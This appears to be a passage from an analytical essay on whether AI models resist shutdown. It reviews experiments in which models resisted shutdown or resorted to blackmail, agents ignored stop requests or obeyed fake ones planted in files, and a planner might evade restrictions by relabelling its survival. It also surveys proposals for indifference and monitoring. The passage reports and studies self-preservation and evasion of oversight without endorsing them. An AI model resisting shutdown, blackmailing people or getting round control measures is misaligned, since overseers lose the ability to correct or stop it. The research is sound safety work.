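Today's language-model agents lack closure, so if one resists shutdown, the organisational account doesn't explain why. The model may resist because staying on would help it achieve another goal, or because training made staying on a final goal. It may also be imitating human writing, which is full of characters who fight for their lives, or it may have misread its instructions.

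Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

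Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the researchers said the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and fell to 2 per cent only when they said shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models resisted shutdown because they were confused. When they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen just by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from conflicting or unclear instructions. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If continuing to run had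 been the models' final goal, this news should have made them resist more.

Yet Chin reports that Schlatter's group, Palisade Research, found more resistance when it told models they would never run again. Only the DeepMind message mentioned a better replacement, which weakens an instrumental reason to continue because the replacement could do the remaining work. But "you will never run again" also sounds like a line from a story about a machine that fights back, so imitation could also explain the difference in results.

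### Stories and stated reasons

Anthropic also tested sixteen models by having them handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and came across compromising information about him. The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Mao (2026) reports in *Existential Indifference* that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

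Anthropic later trained a model on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. According to Chin, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and newer Claude models score at or near zero. This is some evidence for imitation, because if stories can reduce the behaviour, other stories may have encouraged it. But the training also included principles, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the stories.

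*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training on text can produce self-preserving behaviour. The researchers trained models on answers that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The trained models' answers opposed shutdown on the grounds that context, working relationships and unfinished work would be lost. The models had learned from examples to give these instrumental-sounding reasons, so a model's stated reasons for continuing to run are weak evidence of what causes its behaviour.

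Comparing a model's advice in two roles avoids relying on its stated reasons. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures twice, casting it first as the system facing replacement and then as the proposed successor. It measures how often the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The bias was strongest when the successor was less than 2 per cent better. This reversal shows that the role affects the advice, but a model that has learned to argue for whichever side it is given would also reverse its advice.

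### Tests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to stop requests in the middle of programming work. In each of 63,000 tests, they inserted a stop request into a record of an agent at work and observed the model's response. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

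The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming tasks. The rate was 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three sets.

Telling an agent that the requesting team had cancelled its task produced the least non-compliance in all three sets. This would be expected if agents failed to comply in order to finish their tasks, because a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. But on SWE-chat the rate was barely lower than for an order from a human overseer (0.3 per cent against 0.4 per cent), and in earlier runs without the signature check, the overseer's order produced the least non-compliance. Cancelling the task also withdraws the instruction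 to work on it, so a model that simply follows its latest instructions would stop too.

Some non-compliance was clearly confusion. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its computing budget as a reason to hurry, although the message also told it to stop. Other refusals look like sensible caution. Without the signature check, Fable 5 had a non-compliance rate of 23 per cent on Terminal-Bench, up from 0, but it obeyed only one of 32 fake stop requests planted in files and other data, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

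None of these experiments distinguishes an instrumental reason for avoiding shutdown from imitation, and none shows that a model has continuing to run as a final goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests whether a small model chooses to keep running or stop, notes that a preference for running does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. The DeepMind result shows that misread instructions can account for much apparent resistance. A more informative experiment would give a model a task it could complete only by shutting down, with clear instructions and wording unlike any familiar story. A model pursuing the task should then shut down, while one whose final goal was to keep running should not.

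Altman thinks that behaviour alone cannot reliably separate the two and proposes another test. It feeds a record of an agent's states, actions and rewards into a separate network, then measures how strongly two halves of the network's encoding depend on each other. Altman expected stronger dependence in agents that have their own continuation as a final goal. The test correctly classified simple simulated agents whose goals he had set, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of controls. In principle, the test can also detect only differences that appear in the record, so two agents that left exactly the same record would get the same score.

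### Is a reason to continue enough?

Even if a goal gives a system a reason to keep running, it may have stronger reasons to stop. Thorstad uses this point to criticise the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, preserving itself would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
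2. So agents with such goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals. If the drone values the finished count at 10 and doing what its operators ask at 20, resisting shutdown would gain it 10 and lose it 20. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say which goals agents will have and how much each will matter to them. They also have to explain why an agent would risk a catastrophe that would defeat many of those goals.

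Mathematical versions of the argument also need further assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent might prefer to continue but prefer to stop if asked, and the request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful.

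Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a conclusion similar to Thornley's by assuming that every reward function that fits an agent's training is equally likely. Thorstad thinks this assumption badly underestimates how well training generalises. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

These objections refute the claim that catastrophe follows from instrumental convergence alone, but not the weaker claim that many goals give a system some reason to stay on. How much weight a trained system gives to a request to stop remains an empirical question. In Biyani and colleagues' SWE-chat tests, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

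### Fourie's Aristotelian argument

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals follow from what AI systems are. For Aristotle, a natural thing has its own source of change, while an artefact does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from their design, training and use.

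Aristotle called a condition hypothetically necessary if an end can't be achieved without it. A bed must be stable and roughly level for someone to sleep on it, and an AI system must keep running to finish a long task. Other apparent goals may arise by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact in ways that nobody planned. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt.

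Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than treat them as bugs they can eliminate. For instance, they could limit what a system can do or shorten the period over which it plans. Suppose the drone earns 1 point an hour for counting birds and would lose 10 points by resisting shutdown. Resisting is worthwhile if the drone plans 100 hours ahead, but not if it plans only 5 hours ahead. But a short planning period also makes the drone worse at long tasks.

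Fourie's argument from hypothetical necessity doesn't show that a tendency to resist shutdown is unavoidable. A bed must be level, but it doesn't level itself. Similarly, a task can require a running system without the system acting to stay on. Whether it does depends on what it learned in training. Developers can also make stopping on request one of the system's ends, which makes a working off switch necessary too. Fourie's practical advice is still reasonable, because developers can't anticipate every interaction.

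### Persistence without an agent

Some things last by repairing themselves without planning to survive. Constructor theory, an approach to physics developed by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, asks which transformations are possible. One can use it to work out what any self-repairing system needs, without assuming that the system is an agent:

- It needs a stored recipe that it can copy accurately, such as DNA or a file of weights.
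- It must take in resources and get rid of waste.
- Whatever does the repairs will eventually fail, so something must protect, repair or replace it.

A bacterium meets these requirements, and AI systems may meet them collectively with the people and firms around them. Developers copy weights and code, power companies supply electricity, and technicians replace broken machines. This arrangement can last without any single model aiming at survival, and switching off one model may make little difference to it, just as a firm can replace a model it depends on.

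The requirements apply only if such a system is to keep repairing itself. Many systems wear out instead, so physics does not force them to preserve themselves. The requirements are also much looser than closure of constraints. But they point to a difficulty with shutdown that does not depend on what any model is trying to do. A hospital might keep an unsafe system running because its staff no longer know how to work without it. Testing how the model responds to a stop request would not detect this dependence.

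### Should machines be vulnerable?

Some researchers want to give machines a stake in their own survival. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose agents that their surroundings can damage and that nobody resets when they fail. To survive, such an agent would have to keep its options open, which the researchers measure by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later. Because other agents can increase or reduce its options, the researchers expect it to learn to protect those it depends on, and eventually to treat their welfare as part of its own.

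The strongest objection comes from an experiment they cite in support. Pairs of simulated agents each had to keep their own internal variables in range. Agents that could merely observe a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the partner's condition was part of their own drive. In a simple version, an agent tries to reduce

D = D(self) + w·D(partner),

where each D on the right is a distance from a healthy state and w is the weight given to the partner. Suppose sharing food moves the agent 1 unit further from its healthy state and brings its partner 3 units closer. Sharing then reduces the total only if w is more than 1/3. If w is 0, the agent has no reason to share, however vulnerable it is. In this experiment, the designers supplied the care by including the partner in the drive.

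The proposal would also give agents a direct reason to resist shutdown, because an agent that has permanently stopped can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that their agents might resist, but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also suggest that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. They cite no experiment that tests this, and an agent that cares about a patient might resist shutdown to keep looking after them.

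### Or should they be indifferent?

Mao proposes the opposite, a system with no preference for its own continuation as such. Let U be the value the system gives to a state of the world and G the degree to which that state achieves its goal. Take two states, s and s′, that differ only in whether the system is running. The system is indifferent in Mao's sense if, for every such pair,

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

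Running is then worth exactly what it adds to the goal. For a drone that would find two more birds by staying on, that is two birds, or nothing if another drone would find them anyway.

But Omohundro's chess program meets this definition, because it values only winning. The definition rules out valuing survival as a final goal, but not as a means to other goals. Mao accepts that an indifferent system might resist a mistaken shutdown for the sake of its goal, and proposes further measures. Developers would reward the system only within a single episode, reward it for helping a successor, and prevent its planning from treating its own existence as a variable. Mao admits that a capable planner might evade this last restriction by describing its survival as something else, such as "task continuity".

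It would also be hard to tell whether the indifference was real. Mao trained a small version of Llama on 500 synthetic passages and found that it then expressed less concern for its future when describing itself. Mao acknowledges that this shows only that a model can learn to sound indifferent, which doesn't establish that it lacks a preference to continue.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues go further by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent chooses each possible length equally often and does as well as it can within that length. This removes the instrumental reason to prolong a run, but Thorstad points out that it can reduce the agent's reward, and that the loss grows with the benefit of running longer. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 9 in a long one, an ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 9, while a neutral one averages 5.

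On the organisational account, indifference in the control program may not be enough either. The island factory's programs could satisfy Mao's equation while its robots kept replacing every worn part. The factory would still be maintaining itself, so it would still have continuation as an intrinsic goal.

### What a developer could monitor

If closure is what matters, developers should track who maintains each part of a system. They could start with a table like the one for the booking agent, add the power supply and the accounts that pay for everything, and record how long each constraint would last without maintenance. They would still need to test how the system responds to stop requests, since the drone could resist being stopped without having closure.

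This gives a rough measure of how long the system could run without people. Suppose its chips would last five years and its software six months, but somebody has to top up its account every 30 days. It could run alone for at most 30 days. If it earned enough to cover its costs, which the OpenLife agents failed to do, the limit would rise to six months. If it also learned to maintain its software, the limit would rise to five years. An unplanned rise would be a warning sign even if the system had never refused an instruction.

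Developers could also map which parts maintain which others and look for loops that no longer include a person. For example, when a model writes code for training its successor, developers could check whether engineers still review that code and can block its use. The map would also need to cover groups of agents, because agents might maintain one another even if none could maintain itself.

To test for regulation, developers could stop maintaining one part of an isolated copy of the system and watch whether the copy repairs or replaces that part without being asked. They could also leave one essential job to people, such as renewing the account or authorising new hardware. The system would then stop if people did nothing, so shutting it down would not depend on its cooperation. This safeguard would work only as long as the system could not get that job done another way, which developers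 would also have to monitor.
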